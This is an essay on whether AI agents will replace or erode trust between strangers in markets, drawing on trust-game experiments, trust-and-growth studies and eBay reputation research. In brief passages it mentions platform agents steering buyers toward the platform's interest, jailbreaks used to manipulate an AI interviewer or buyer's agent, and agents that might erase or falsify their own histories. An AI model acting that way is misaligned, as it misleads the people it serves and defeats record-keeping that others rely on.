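# Will AI agents replace interpersonal trust in markets or corrode it?

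## What trust does in a market and what can replace it

Strangers can trade only if each expects the other to keep their side of the deal, or if something protects them when the other does not. Economists and sociologists have long studied this as a problem of trust. AI agents can now search, bargain and pay on a person's behalf, but people who want to cheat can use the same technology. AI agents may therefore make trust between people less necessary, or give people less reason to trust each other.

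A buyer finds a second-hand camera online for $100 that is worth $130 to them. They have never met the seller, who wants the money first. Once the buyer pays, the seller can send the camera, send a broken one or send nothing. Paying first is an act of trust, meaning that the buyer accepts being vulnerable to the seller's choice because they expect the seller to act well. The seller is trustworthy if they send the camera when they could have kept the money and sent nothing. Buyers can misjudge sellers, either by trusting a cheat or by turning away an honest seller.

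The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1972 that "virtually every commercial transaction has within itself an element of trust". Algan and Cahuc (2013), in *Trust, Growth and Well-being*, explain that this is because nobody in a complex society can write, let alone enforce, a contract that covers everything that might happen. Arai (2009), in *Defining Trust Using Expected Utility Theory*, gives the example of an employment contract, which could not specify how someone is to work every minute of the day. The camera listing is similarly incomplete, because "good condition" leaves a lot to the seller's discretion. A buyer who cannot trust the seller to use that discretion fairly has to spend money on checking and enforcement, or walk away.

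### Trust and assurance

*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced the experiment that most researchers now use to measure trust. Two anonymous players start with $10 each. The first may send any part of it to the second, and the experimenters triple the amount sent. The second player then decides how much to give back. Nobody can build a reputation, sign a contract or punish anyone. If both players cared only about their own money, the second would keep everything and the first, expecting this, would send nothing.

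In practice, 30 of the 32 first players sent something, according to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a teaching summary of the experiment. The average amount sent was $5.16, and five players sent the full $10. Of the 28 second players whose partner had sent more than a dollar, 12 gave back more than the partner had sent, and another 12 gave back a dollar or nothing. On average, the senders lost about 50 cents. When the experimenters showed a new group a summary of these results, the average amount sent hardly changed, but the second players gave back more and the average sender gained $1.10, though the statistical evidence for that improvement is fairly weak.

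Many other studies have reached the same basic finding. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Senders often lose money, and Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, remark that people who saw trust only as an investment would "keep making bad investments". Presumably, some senders act out of regard for the other player as well as the hope of a return.

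Outside the laboratory, people seldom have to rely on trust alone. In *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan*, Toshio Yamagishi and Midori Yamagishi (1994) distinguish trust from assurance, the expectation that someone will keep their side of a deal because rules or incentives make cheating unprofitable. A buyer who thinks a camera seller is a decent person has trust, but one who knows the seller gets no money until the camera arrives has assurance and needs no opinion of the seller.

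The distinction helps explain a puzzle about Japan. Observers often describe Japanese business as unusually trusting, yet in the Yamagishis' survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents, the Americans had more trust in people in general, while the Japanese saw more use in dealing through personal relations. Their samples were not nationally representative, but Yamagishi, in *Cross-societal experimentation on trust*, cites an older, nationally representative survey in which 47% of Americans and 26% of Japanese said that most people can be trusted. This question is the usual measure of generalised trust, meaning how far people expect strangers to be honest. The Yamagishis' explanation is that long, mutually committed relationships play a larger part in Japanese society, and these supply assurance. With that assurance, people can evidently do a lot of reliable business without thinking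 well of strangers.

Assurance of this sort covers only existing partners, though, and the better the offers elsewhere, the more people give up by staying with them. In the Yamagishis' account, trust in strangers helps people leave. Assurance that worked between strangers would also help them leave, without requiring that trust.

### How much trust a deal requires

The sociologist James Coleman treated the decision to trust as a bet. *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (Coleman, 1982) retells the story of a Norwegian shipowner who rang the London merchant bank Hambros on a Friday afternoon because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash. The bank's manager arranged the payment within minutes, with nothing signed. On Coleman's analysis, the manager had to weigh how much the bank stood to gain, how much it stood to lose, and how likely the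 shipowner was to repay.

Write G for the gain if the other side performs, L for the loss if it cheats, and p for the chance that it performs. The deal is worth making, for someone indifferent to risk, when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

pG > (1 − p)L, which rearranges to p > L/(G + L).

The right-hand side is the required trust, the lowest chance of honest performance at which the deal is worth making. For the camera, G is $30 and L is $100, so the required trust is 100/130, or about 77%.

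Now add escrow, an arrangement in which a third party or a program holds the payment until the buyer confirms delivery. Suppose it costs the buyer $5 and returns $80 if the deal fails. The gain from an honest sale drops to $25. The loss from a dishonest one drops much further, to $25 as well (the $100 price plus the $5 fee, less the $80 refund). Required trust is now 50%. The buyer's average result depends on how many sellers are honest:

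| Honest sellers | Without escrow | With escrow |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +$23.50 | +$22.50 |
| 90% | +$17 | +$20 |
| 60% | −$22 | +$5 |

If fraud cuts the honest share from 90% to 60%, buyers without escrow stop buying. Those with escrow continue, but their average gain falls from $20 to $5. When the honest share is above about 94% on these figures, escrow is not worth its fee, so trust saves buyers that money.

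Cheaper protection makes the most difference to small purchases. If a $10 item is worth $13 to the buyer, a $5 fee for protection would exceed the $3 gain from buying it.

Algan and Cahuc reach the same threshold in a model of joint investment, and in their model a small fall in honesty near that threshold can close the market. Two people each invest a sum I. Each gains Y if both are honest, and an honest person paired with a cheat loses I. Honest people invest only if their share of the population exceeds I/(Y + I). Below that share they all stay out, so anyone still willing to deal must be a cheat, and nobody invests.

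The formula does not account for how much people dislike being cheated, apart from losing the money. Bohnet, Herrmann and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Outcomes in the Trust Game*, call this betrayal aversion and report that earlier experiments found it in eight countries, from Brazil to Oman. If the camera buyer would pay $20 to avoid the feeling, required trust rises to 80% without escrow. It also rises with escrow, to 64%, because a refund does not make up for the feeling. With 60% of sellers honest, this buyer would not buy even with escrow. The formula also assumes that escrow does not change how sellers behave. In practice, a seller who cannot collect without delivering has less reason to cheat, so escrow may also make delivery more likely.

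Required trust is different from warranted trust (the actual chance that the other side will keep its side of the deal), and both are different from what people believe that chance to be. Buyers act on what they believe, so someone who thinks 85% of sellers are honest when 60% are will buy the camera without escrow and lose $22 on average. Someone who thinks only 40% are honest will refuse the escrow deal, even though it would have left them better off on average.

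Bohnet and colleagues ran an experiment in Oman, the United States and Vietnam in which required and warranted trust changed separately. A first player could settle for 10 points each or trust a second player, who could then share fairly (15 each) or cheat (25 for the second player, 5 for the first). Here G and L are both 5, so required trust is 50%. Before playing, the first player could add 5 points to any one payoff that followed from trusting. About two-thirds of first players added the points to what they would get if cheated, which reduced required trust to zero. About a third instead promised the second player a bonus for sharing fairly. This left required trust unchanged, and the second player still earned more by cheating.

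Second players who had been promised the bonus were honest about half the time, three times as often as those facing an insured partner. The insured players still earned more on average, so protection took the place of trust even though their partners were less honest.

### AI agents and their principals

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as searching, bargaining and paying, for someone, called its principal. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) use "principal" for any person, firm or platform that deploys an agent, so the camera's buyer and seller might each have an agent. The buyer's agent could read the seller's whole sales history, look for the same photographs in other listings, ask for the serial number, propose escrow and pursue the refund.

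Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its users. A platform's agent has better access to the platform's own data, but it may steer the buyer towards whatever suits the platform. A buyer who delegates to either kind of agent becomes less exposed to the seller and more exposed to the agent and the company behind it.

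### The argument for substitution

Substitution is a fall in required trust because checking, enforcement or insurance does the work that trust did. The argument that AI agents will bring it about has four premises:

1. Trust helps trade by saving the cost of checking and enforcing.
2. AI agents make checking and enforcing cheap.
3. They check the things that matter to the people trading.
4. The savings exceed the new risks that agents bring.

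Arrow's reasoning supports the first premise, as does Arai's point that trust raises efficiency partly by cutting the cost of monitoring. But the premise could be incomplete. If trust also helps economies in ways unrelated to monitoring, cheap monitoring will not replace all of it. Research on trust and economic growth is relevant to whether trust has these other benefits.

Shahidi and colleagues make the fullest case for the second premise. They start from Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that much of an economy's organisation reflects transaction costs, which are the costs of learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and monitoring whether the other side complies. They argue that agents can do these tasks at very low marginal cost. In markets where the seller knows more than the buyer, such as used cars or insurance, an agent can keep comparing sources and spotting discrepancies long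 after a person would have given up. Through an agent, someone who buys a home once a decade can draw on the experience of millions of transactions. They also expect enforcement and identity checks to become so much cheaper that people could negotiate over purchases too small to be worth the trouble today.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, likewise expect agents to reduce the frictions of trade substantially. They add that two programs, unlike human traders, may be able to read each other's source code before they act. Theorists have shown that this can sustain cooperation even in a single encounter where each side would otherwise do better by cheating. Commitments of this kind, and escrow run by software, could reassure strangers who will never meet again.

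Both chapters argue from theory and early examples, and Shahidi and colleagues call the net effect on welfare an empirical question. They also note that many economists expected the internet to wipe out price differences between sellers because it made comparing prices so easy. The differences largely persisted, partly because sellers found new ways to make their prices hard to compare. If checking becomes easy, sellers with something to hide may likewise find ways to make it harder.

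The third premise looks safest for goods like the camera, which either works or does not. It looks much weaker for credence goods, such as repairs or medical advice, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. Arai notes that a patient's recovery depends on the condition of the equipment and of the patient as well as on the doctor's choice of treatment, so a bad result does not prove bad conduct. Escrow is little help if the buyer cannot tell whether to release the money. Hadfield and Koh raise another difficulty, that people cannot spell out everything they want. An agent told to find a working camera may confirm that it works but miss that the buyer wanted an unmarked one to give as a present.

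On the fourth premise, both chapters predict new frictions, some caused directly by the savings. When applying for a job takes almost no effort, employers receive several times as many applications, and Shahidi and colleagues point out that employers can then learn little about an applicant's effort from a tailored letter. They expect platforms to restore some of the friction, for instance by charging people to post. They also expect it to become harder to spot one person operating many fake identities once most online activity comes from agents. They warn of jailbreaks, inputs written to make an AI system ignore its rules, and give the example of a job candidate who manipulates an AI interviewer. A dishonest seller could try the same on a buyer's agent.

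Hadfield and Koh are more concerned with missing institutions. People and firms have legal identities, so others can sue them and keep records on them. AI agents have no comparable registration system. Making the principal answer for everything an agent does would depart from usual legal practice, because the law rarely holds people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor control. Without robust record-keeping, agents might also erase or falsify their own histories.

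Hadfield and Koh's warning about correlated mistakes matters for the camera example because copies of one agent tend to make the same errors. If a million buyers rely on the same agent and a fraudster finds a listing that fools it, the losses will happen at the same time, and whoever promised each buyer an $80 refund may not be able to pay.

### The argument for corrosion

Corrosion is a fall in warranted trust, or in people's belief that others are honest. The argument for it is shorter:

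1. AI makes deception cheap.
2. Defences lag behind.
3. People respond by trusting less.

The first premise uses the same logic as the substitution argument. Fraudsters also have transaction costs, such as finding victims, writing to them, keeping up a conversation and inventing a plausible seller. An agent that can bargain at length for an honest buyer can also do all of this for a fraudster. Establishing how far this has already happened requires fraud data.

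Defences may lag behind fraud partly because a fraudster can adopt a new tool alone, while many defences work only once many people have joined. For example, proof-of-personhood systems certify that an account belongs to a unique person, in one case by scanning the iris. Shahidi and colleagues say these systems could stop fake identities, but only with mass adoption and a large restructuring of existing services. A big platform, however, can see all its users' traffic and install a new filter for everyone at once, so the lag is likely to differ a good deal between markets.

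The third premise is about people, who can also buy protection or retreat to partners they already know, though retreating is hard on honest newcomers. They may also overreact. Coleman describes about a hundred instrument makers around Nuremberg at the start of the 1980s. Many had had bad experiences with apprentices, and nearly all had stopped taking them. They no longer trusted young people as a class and were prepared to let their crafts die with them, though some of the young people they turned away would surely have completed their apprenticeships. Escrow would not have helped, because it cannot return the years of teaching a master risks on an apprentice.

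Substitution and corrosion can happen together. In the camera market, 90% of sellers were honest at first, and buyers needed at least 77% to be honest before they would trade, a margin of 13 percentage points. Fraud then cut the honest share to 60%, but escrow lowered the required share to 50%, so trade continues with a margin of 10 points. If the honest share fell further, to 45%, the same escrow would no longer be enough, and buyers would need a fuller refund or a way to tell honest sellers from the rest.

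## What research on trust and economic growth shows

Countries where more people say they trust strangers have tended to grow faster. Making it cheaper for people to check on each other could bring the same benefit only if trust causes that growth, and does so by reducing what people spend on checking and on enforcing agreements.

### A model in which people pay to check

Zak and Knack (2001), in *Trust and Growth*, use a model of a whole economy to argue that trust saves money. People can invest their savings only through a broker, whom they meet by chance and deal with once. Only the broker knows what the investment earned, and he can keep some of the money. Savers can limit the theft by investigating, but they lose wages for every hour they spend investigating.

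Write *a* for the sum invested, *R* for what each dollar should return, *w* for the wage and *e* for the time spent checking. The saver receives *Ra* × *η*, where *η* is the share of the money that the broker hands over. More checking raises *η*, but by less and less. The saver therefore stops checking when

*w* = *Ra* × ∂*η*/∂*e*,

which is the point where a little more checking recovers exactly what it costs in wages. Someone who invested $10,000 at 10% should get back $11,000. If they earn $100 a day, another day of checking is worthwhile only if it raises the broker's honest share by more than about 0.9 percentage points.

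The share also depends on courts and regulators, on informal penalties such as guilt and gossip, and on how alike the saver and broker are. Brokers in the model cheat less when the saver is similar to them. Where these protections are strong, savers check less and work more. Zak and Knack define trust in a society as the total time people do not spend checking.

Low trust makes this economy poorer in two ways. Time spent checking on brokers produces nothing, so incomes are lower. People also save less, because they have to decide how much to save before they know whether they will get a bad broker. This leaves firms with less capital and reduces later output. If people expect to lose enough to brokers, they save too little for the economy to grow at all. This low-trust poverty trap is more likely where society is deeply divided and institutions are weak.

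An AI agent that could investigate a broker for a few cents would reduce both losses. Savers could work instead of investigating brokers, and they would save more if they expected to get their money back. Under Zak and Knack's definition, this would be a high-trust society even if everyone thought brokers were crooks. They note that their definition resembles what the Yamagishis call assurance. Their model therefore gives a reason to expect protection against cheating to help growth, whether it comes from good character, good courts or good software. But the model assumes that checking works, and a patient who spends an hour investigating a doctor's advice may be cheated just as badly as one who doesn't.

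### How strong the link is

Studies usually measure trust with the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries whether "most people can be trusted" or "you can't be too careful". In Zak and Knack's sample, the share who said most people can be trusted ranged from 5.5% in Peru to 61.2% in Norway.

Knack and Keefer (1997), in *Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?*, compared 29 market economies from 1980 to 1992. Among countries with similar initial incomes, schooling and prices of investment goods, those where trust was 10 percentage points higher grew about 0.8 percentage points a year faster. Membership of clubs and associations, another common measure of social ties, had no such link with economic performance.

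Zak and Knack expanded the sample to 41 economies, mostly by adding poorer ones, and studied 1970 to 1992. Countries with trust ten points higher tended to grow about 0.6 percentage points faster a year, when average growth in the sample was 1.9%. They also tended to invest more, by about 1.3% of GDP. But when Zak and Knack compared countries with the same investment rate, more than two-thirds of the link between trust and growth remained. They suggest that the data may miss investment in ideas, or that trust also helps in ways other than raising investment.

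Later researchers found the link between trust and growth less dependable. Roth's *Trust and Growth* (2024) reviews two studies that re-ran the earlier analyses with many combinations of variables. Beugelsdijk and colleagues (2004) judged Zak and Knack's results moderately to highly robust, but Knack and Keefer's robust only in a limited sense. Berggren and colleagues (2008) used data from the 1990s for 63 countries. Once they removed outliers, China in particular, the link was statistically significant in only 10% of 1,140 regressions.

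Roth's analysis covers 75 economies from 1980 to 2019, which makes it possible to study changes within countries as well as differences between them. Growth rises with trust until about 44% of people say most others can be trusted, and then falls. Most countries are well below that point. An earlier study by Roth, with 35 countries, put the peak at 30%, so the peak's position is uncertain.

| Study | Economies | Period | Extra annual growth with 10 points more trust |
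|---|---|---|---|
| Knack and Keefer | 29 | 1980–92 | 0.8 points |
| Zak and Knack | 41 | 1970–92 | 0.6 points |
| Berggren and colleagues | 63 | 1990–2000 | 0.6 points, but little left without outliers |
| Roth | 75 | 1980–2019 | 0.5 points when trust rises from 20% to 30% |

Roth offers several reasons why a country might have too much trust. People who cooperate easily can form lobbies that block reform, or help each other get around rules that benefit everyone. They may also become complacent and innovate less. Butler, Giuliano and Guiso have found that individuals can also trust too much. The camera buyer who overestimates sellers' honesty is an example. An agent that checked sellers would stop this buyer from making bad purchases and allow an overly suspicious buyer to make good ones.

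### Whether trust causes growth

Prosperity might also produce trust. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2015) suggests that people may take economic success as a sign that their fellow citizens are trustworthy. Trust and growth could then reinforce each other. This is hard to rule out with Zak and Knack's data, because about half of their trust figures come from surveys taken midway through the growth period and the rest from later ones. Zak and Knack respond that countries' trust levels barely changed relative to one another between the survey rounds of 1981 and 1990–91. They add that rapid growth can break up communities and reduce trust, in which case reverse causation would make trust's benefit look smaller than it is.

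Because growth may itself raise trust, one study used religion to help separate cause from effect. The Catholic, Muslim and Orthodox shares of the population helped predict trust and could not be a result of recent growth. The part of trust that religion predicted had almost the same link with growth as trust itself, though its link with investment was statistically weaker. This method works only if religion affects growth through trust alone, which is doubtful. Stulz and Williamson (2003) found that lenders have weaker legal rights in Catholic countries than in Protestant ones, which could slow growth regardless of how much people trust each other.

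*Inherited Trust and Growth* (Algan and Cahuc, 2010) estimates how trusting people in different countries were in 1935, when nobody surveyed trust around the world. Children take some of their trust from their parents, so the descendants of emigrants may still reflect the trust that was common in their ancestors' country when their family left. Algan and Cahuc used the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about trust, their ancestors' country, and how many of their parents and grandparents were born in the United States.

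They used these answers to estimate the trust that people from 24 places of origin had brought with them in two periods. For 1935, they used groups whose families had probably left by 1910, such as immigrants' children born before that year. For 2000, they used later generations, such as immigrants' children born between 1910 and 1975. They compared people of similar age, education, income and religion so that a difference in trust between groups such as French-Americans and Swedish-Americans would reflect their origins.

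Inherited trust changed a good deal between the two periods. French-Americans in the 1935 group were 4 percentage points more trusting than Swedish-Americans in that group. French-Americans in the 2000 group were 4.7 points less trusting than the 1935 Swedish-Americans, while Swedish-Americans had become more trusting. Algan and Cahuc found that countries whose inherited trust had risen relative to Sweden's had also become richer relative to Sweden. The changes in trust accounted for 45% of the variation in the changes in income. Because the method compares each country with its own past, permanent features such as geography cannot explain the result.

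To show the size of the effect, they calculated how much richer countries would have been in 2000 with Sweden's level of inherited trust. The estimates were 6% for the United Kingdom, 7% for Germany, 11% for France, 17% for Italy, 59% for Mexico, 69% for Russia and 546% for Africa, which they treated as one place of origin. The estimate for Africa deserves little weight because most Americans of African origin descend from people whom slave traders brought over long before 1910, and their answers may reflect how the United States has treated them more than trust in Africa. The overall result still holds when Africa is excluded.

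Small samples are a more general problem. Algan and Cahuc kept places of origin with little more than 15 respondents, and Müller, Uslaner and Torgler (2012), in a comment also titled *Inherited Trust and Growth*, object that most of the 1935 estimates rest on tiny samples. They do not dispute the link with growth, but they urge caution about the 1935 figures, which form one side of every comparison. The method also cannot rule out that something else, such as a war or a dictatorship, reduced both a country's trust and its later income. Algan and Cahuc allowed for changes in political institutions and in earlier income, but they could not measure every such influence.

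Together, the studies make it likely that trust contributes to growth, especially where trust is low, but none reliably estimates how much.

### What the survey question measures

The economist Edward Glaeser and colleagues raised doubts in 2000 about what the survey question measures. People who say that most others can be trusted may think well of strangers, or they may live somewhere cheats rarely get away with it. Zak and Knack accepted this ambiguity because their definition of trust includes protection by the law, though they acknowledged that some respondents may have had only informal dealings in mind. In *Social Capital* (2004), Durlauf and Fafchamps find conceptual and statistical problems across research on social capital, a loose term that covers trust, shared norms and social networks.

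Survey answers about trust do have some connection with behaviour. Experimenters deliberately "lost" wallets in various European countries and the United States, and Zak and Knack report that more came back with their contents where surveyed trust was higher. Returning a wallet requires honesty rather than trust, so the survey may be a fair guide to how much trust is warranted.

If so, part of what looks like the benefit of trust is the benefit of honesty, which makes trust harder to replace. Checking and escrow protect a buyer from dishonest sellers but do not replace the good deals that honest sellers would have offered. In the camera example, escrow kept buyers in the market when fraud increased, but they still gained much less than before. An agent could recover more of that loss by picking out the honest sellers, or by making cheating so unprofitable that the others behaved honestly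 too.

### How trust might help an economy

Trade and finance between strangers most resemble the camera purchase. Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales found in 2009 that European countries trade more with each other when their people trust each other more. In earlier work, they found that less trusting people are less willing to buy shares, and that Italian households in areas with more social capital are more likely to use cheques and own shares. Bottazzi and colleagues (2016) found that venture capitalists are more likely to invest in countries whose people they are more likely to trust.

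Cheaper checking could replace much of this trust. An agent could confirm that a foreign supplier exists, compare its shipping records with its invoices, or look for inconsistencies in a company's accounts. An investor who avoids the stock market because all companies seem crooked might invest if someone reliable had checked the accounts. A venture capitalist has a harder problem, because the return depends on how hard the founders work and how well they use their judgement after they get the money, which even honest accounts cannot show.

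Trust also matters inside firms. Knack and Keefer, as summarised by Roth, argue that entrepreneurs who have to watch their partners, employees and suppliers have less time to develop new products, and that managers often have to rely on employees whose work is difficult to monitor. If monitoring took little effort, entrepreneurs would have more time for new products, and managers could delegate tasks with a visible result, such as processing orders or keeping stock at the right level.

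Review by an AI agent would be less useful where head office delegates decisions to benefit from someone's judgement. A regional manager may turn down a large customer because they suspect the customer will not pay. If head office has an agent review every such decision, the agent can confirm that the manager followed the rules, but it may not have the local knowledge behind the suspicion. Head office still needs some confidence in the manager, or it will end up making the decision itself with less information.

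Of the channels linking trust to economic growth, the quality of government would be affected least if buyers and sellers could check on each other more easily. The political scientist Robert Putnam argued that trust helps people cooperate for shared benefits and resist the temptation to free-ride. Roth cites overfishing as an example from this literature. Software could count each boat's catch and so reduce the need to trust other crews. But the crews must first agree on quotas, and someone must then penalise a neighbour who exceeds them.

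Zak and Knack also used an index of property rights that covers corruption and the risk that a government will seize investments or break its contracts. Adding trust to the regression reduced the index's link with growth by only about a fifth, which suggests a limit to what trust can do. Someone who fears that the state will take their factory gains little from knowing that their suppliers are honest, and an AI agent that vets suppliers would not reassure them either.

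Trust may affect innovation through all these channels, since innovation needs outside money, freedom for employees and secure property. In their later survey, Algan and Cahuc list innovation among the areas where trust and economic development interact. An AI agent could check whether a researcher had spent a grant on the agreed equipment, but it would find it much harder to tell an honest failure from a lack of effort.

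### Whether trust matters less where courts work well

Courts offer the closest existing test of whether AI agents can replace trust. A good court, like a checking agent, lets people deal with strangers they do not trust. If this protection replaces trust, extra trust should add less to growth in countries with good courts.

Either result is consistent with the theory. *A theory of social capital and trust* (Dupont and Karpoff, 2025) uses the same formula for required trust as the camera example and adds an explanation of why sellers behave honestly. A seller compares the gain from cheating with three possible losses: legal penalties, lost future business, and lost social capital. Social capital in the paper is what honest dealing is worth to the seller socially and psychologically, so a seller who cheats faces guilt and other people's disapproval. The seller behaves honestly if the losses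 add up to at least the gain.

Suppose the gain from cheating is equally likely to be any amount between nothing and $200, and that a cheating seller would lose $60 in guilt and disapproval, $60 in future business and $40 in expected legal penalties. The total loss is $160, so the seller performs 80% of the time, just above the 77% that the camera purchase requires. If better enforcement raises the expected legal penalty to $60, performance rises to 90%. But sellers and their neighbours may come to see cheating as purely a matter for the law. If guilt and disapproval then fall to $30, the total loss is $150, performance drops to 75% and the buyer doesn't buy the camera.

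Better courts could also lead people to expect honesty and condemn cheats more strongly, so that the social loss would grow along with the legal one. Economists would then call law and social capital complements. They would call them substitutes if the social loss shrank as the legal one grew. Dupont and Karpoff cite Carlin and colleagues (2009), whose model allows for both but who argue that the two are usually substitutes. Dupont and Karpoff also cite evidence that good law and good norms occur together. For example, Knack and Keefer found stronger norms of civic cooperation where property rights and contracts were more secure. This does not show that courts strengthen norms, because trusting societies may find it easier to agree on good laws, as Zak and Knack point out.

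Zak and Knack compared economic growth in 33 countries with business experts' ratings of how reliably each country enforced contracts. Before they controlled for trust, a rating one standard deviation higher went with about 1.1 percentage points more growth a year. Once they did, the figure fell to under half a point and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that enforcement helps growth largely by increasing trust, which they define broadly enough to include assurance. Trust was still clearly linked to growth among countries with equally good enforcement, so in these data courts had not made trust redundant.

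They also found that the link between trust and growth was weaker in countries that started out richer, which is more favourable to substitution. By their coefficients, 10 points more trust went with about 1 point more annual growth in a country with an income of $2,000 a head in 1970, but only about 0.2 points in one with $10,000. Zak and Knack use this result as evidence for the poverty trap, since it means that poor countries catch up with rich ones only if they have enough trust. But rich countries also tend to have better courts, which may partly replace trust. This could also explain Roth's finding that more trust stops helping growth once trust is high.

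Neither result separates the effect of courts from the effects of other things rich countries have, such as insurance, credit records and better schools. Dupont and Karpoff write that empirical research has underexplored how social capital relates to legal and market institutions. The evidence fits partial substitution, in which protection makes extra trust less valuable but not worthless.

AI agents could do more than courts to protect people in some markets. A court case costs far too much for a $100 camera, so good courts do little for small purchases between strangers, and studies of courts may miss what cheap protection could do there. But an agent's checks can't force a cheat to repay the money, as a court can. An agent that finds proof of fraud after the money has gone still needs a court, a platform or a bank to get it back.

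## What online marketplaces did to the need for trust

Strangers routinely buy used goods from each other online with little help from courts. eBay's American site alone hosted more than $37.5 billion of sales in 2020 (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2022, *The impact of socioeconomic and cultural differences on online trade*). Buyers on auction sites usually pay before they receive anything. Escrow would protect them, but *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) notes that buyers who could have used it rarely did. Marketplaces relied more on ratings, refunds and their power to remove sellers.

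### Why strangers might not trade at all

The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 how a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers. Economists call this the lemons problem, after the American slang for a bad car, and Akerlof's main example was used cars.

Suppose a working camera is worth $130 to buyers and a faulty one $30, and buyers cannot tell them apart from the listing. Owners of working cameras will not sell for less than $100. If half the cameras on offer work, buyers will pay at most $80, the average value. Owners of working cameras then withdraw them, even though buyers would pay more than $100 for a camera they knew worked. Only faulty cameras remain, and the price falls to $30. On these figures, working cameras stay on the market only if they make up at least 70% of those on offer.

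Online buyers face adverse selection, because bad sellers have more reason to take part than good ones. Buyers also face moral hazard, because a seller who could do a good job may cut corners once paid, for instance by packing a camera badly. Both problems reduce warranted trust. Resnick and colleagues point out that a traditional shop has some natural safeguards. Customers can inspect a vintage plate before buying it, and the shopkeeper has premises and a local reputation to lose. An eBay seller may work from her kitchen, and almost none of her buyers know anyone who knows her.

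### What each protection changes

A marketplace can make the camera purchase worthwhile by lowering required trust or raising warranted trust. Ratings mainly raise warranted trust. They help buyers choose better sellers and give sellers a reason to behave well, since cheating loses them future sales. But ratings do not refund buyers who are cheated, and sellers with good records can charge more.

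A platform guarantee reduces L, because the buyer gets a refund if the seller cheats. Payment protection, such as a card company's power to reverse a charge, has the same effect, but the card company decides the dispute. Removing bad sellers raises the share of honest sellers and leaves G and L unchanged.

The table applies these protections to the $100 camera in a market where 90% of sellers are initially honest. The assumptions are that a well-rated seller charges $108, that claiming a full refund takes $10 worth of the buyer's time and trouble, and that the platform removes half of the dishonest sellers.

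| Protection | G | L | Required trust | Share of honest sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 | $100 | 77% | 90% |
| Buying from a well-rated seller | $22 | $108 | 83% | Higher, if ratings are informative |
| Guarantee or payment protection | $30 | $10 | 25% | Could rise or fall |
| Removing half the cheats | $30 | $100 | 77% | 95% |

Refunds affect required trust the most, but somebody has to pay for them. If sellers raise prices to cover the cost, G falls.

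### What a good record is worth

eBay's early rating system let buyers and sellers give each other +1, 0 or −1 after a sale. Each listing displayed the seller's net score, which was the number of people who had rated the seller positively minus the number who had rated them negatively. Many studies found that sellers with better scores got higher prices, but some found no effect. Those studies could not fully separate the score from other advantages of experienced sellers, such as better descriptions or quicker replies.

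Resnick and colleagues solved most of this problem with an experiment. One of them, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a score above 2,000. He put together 200 pairs of similar lots and randomly assigned one lot in each pair to his usual name and the other to one of seven new names with no record. He gave buyers the same service under every name.

Swanson sold 63% of the lots listed under the established name and 56% of those listed under the new names. After allowing for unsold lots, the researchers estimated that buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more for lots under the established name, or about $1.20 more on a typical $15 lot. Some of the difference may come from loyal customers, since 23 of the 137 people who bid on the established name's lots had left feedback for Swanson before the experiment, compared with 13 of the 121 who bid on the new names' lots.

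Whether a similar premium is worth paying for the camera depends on how much more reliable the well-rated seller is. A buyer can expect to gain 130*p* − 100 dollars from an unknown seller who performs with probability *p*, and 130*q* − 108 dollars from a well-rated seller who performs with probability *q*. The well-rated seller is the better choice only if *q* exceeds *p* by more than 8/130, or about 6 percentage points. If unknown sellers perform 90% of the time, the well-rated seller has to perform more than 96% of the time.

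Buyers responded less to bad ratings than the researchers expected. In a second experiment, the researchers gave three of the new seller names one or two negative ratings, with comments that the goods were worse than described. Under these names, 14 of 35 lots sold, compared with 16 of 35 under similar names without complaints. Prices did not clearly differ either, though with so few lots the experiment could have missed a small effect.

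Buyers on eBay were ignoring useful information. In data from 1999, sellers with a short, spotless record received a neutral or negative rating on 0.7% of their next sales, compared with 2.5% for sellers with an equally short record and one earlier blemish. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the net score, which hardly changes after one complaint, and did not click through to the details. An AI agent could read every comment on every seller before making an offer.

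Later evidence suggests that a seller's first negative rating can matter a great deal. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) followed eBay sellers over time and found that their sales grew by 5% a week on average before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week afterwards. If those rates lasted for ten weeks, a seller with 100 sales a week would have 43 after a first negative rating, compared with 163 without one. Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster but did much less damage.

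Buyers may not be responsible for the whole drop in sales. A seller whose service is already getting worse will lose customers and attract complaints at the same time, and one who has lost a perfect record may make less effort. Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers receive more negative ratings than usual just before they leave eBay. A reputation gives people less reason to behave well when they no longer expect to need it, or when they can trade again under a new name.

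Even so, eBay would probably have been worse without ratings. Saeedi (2019), in *Reputation and adverse selection*, fitted a model to eBay sellers' histories and used it to estimate what would happen if the reputation system disappeared. Low-quality sellers would gain market share and prices would fall, much as in Akerlof's account.

### When someone else covers the loss

With ratings alone, the buyer bears the loss when a seller cheats. *Reputation and Regulations* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2016) reports that after eBay added a buyer guarantee, sellers with a reputation badge could charge less of a premium. This is consistent with the guarantee substituting for trust in the seller, because a buyer who can get a refund has less reason to pay extra for a seller's reputation.

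The guarantee also led sellers to improve their quality and low-quality sellers to leave the site at a higher rate. A guarantee can do this if the platform takes the refund from the seller who cheated, because cheating is then no longer profitable. Refund claims can also help a platform find sellers it should remove.

eBay's car auctions offer similar evidence that one form of protection can replace another. Che, Katayama and colleagues, in *Warranty, Seller Reputation, and Buyer Experience*, found that cars with a warranty sell for more, but that the warranty adds less to the price when the seller has a more established reputation. More experienced buyers also pay less extra for a warranty, perhaps because they are better at judging cars and sellers for themselves.

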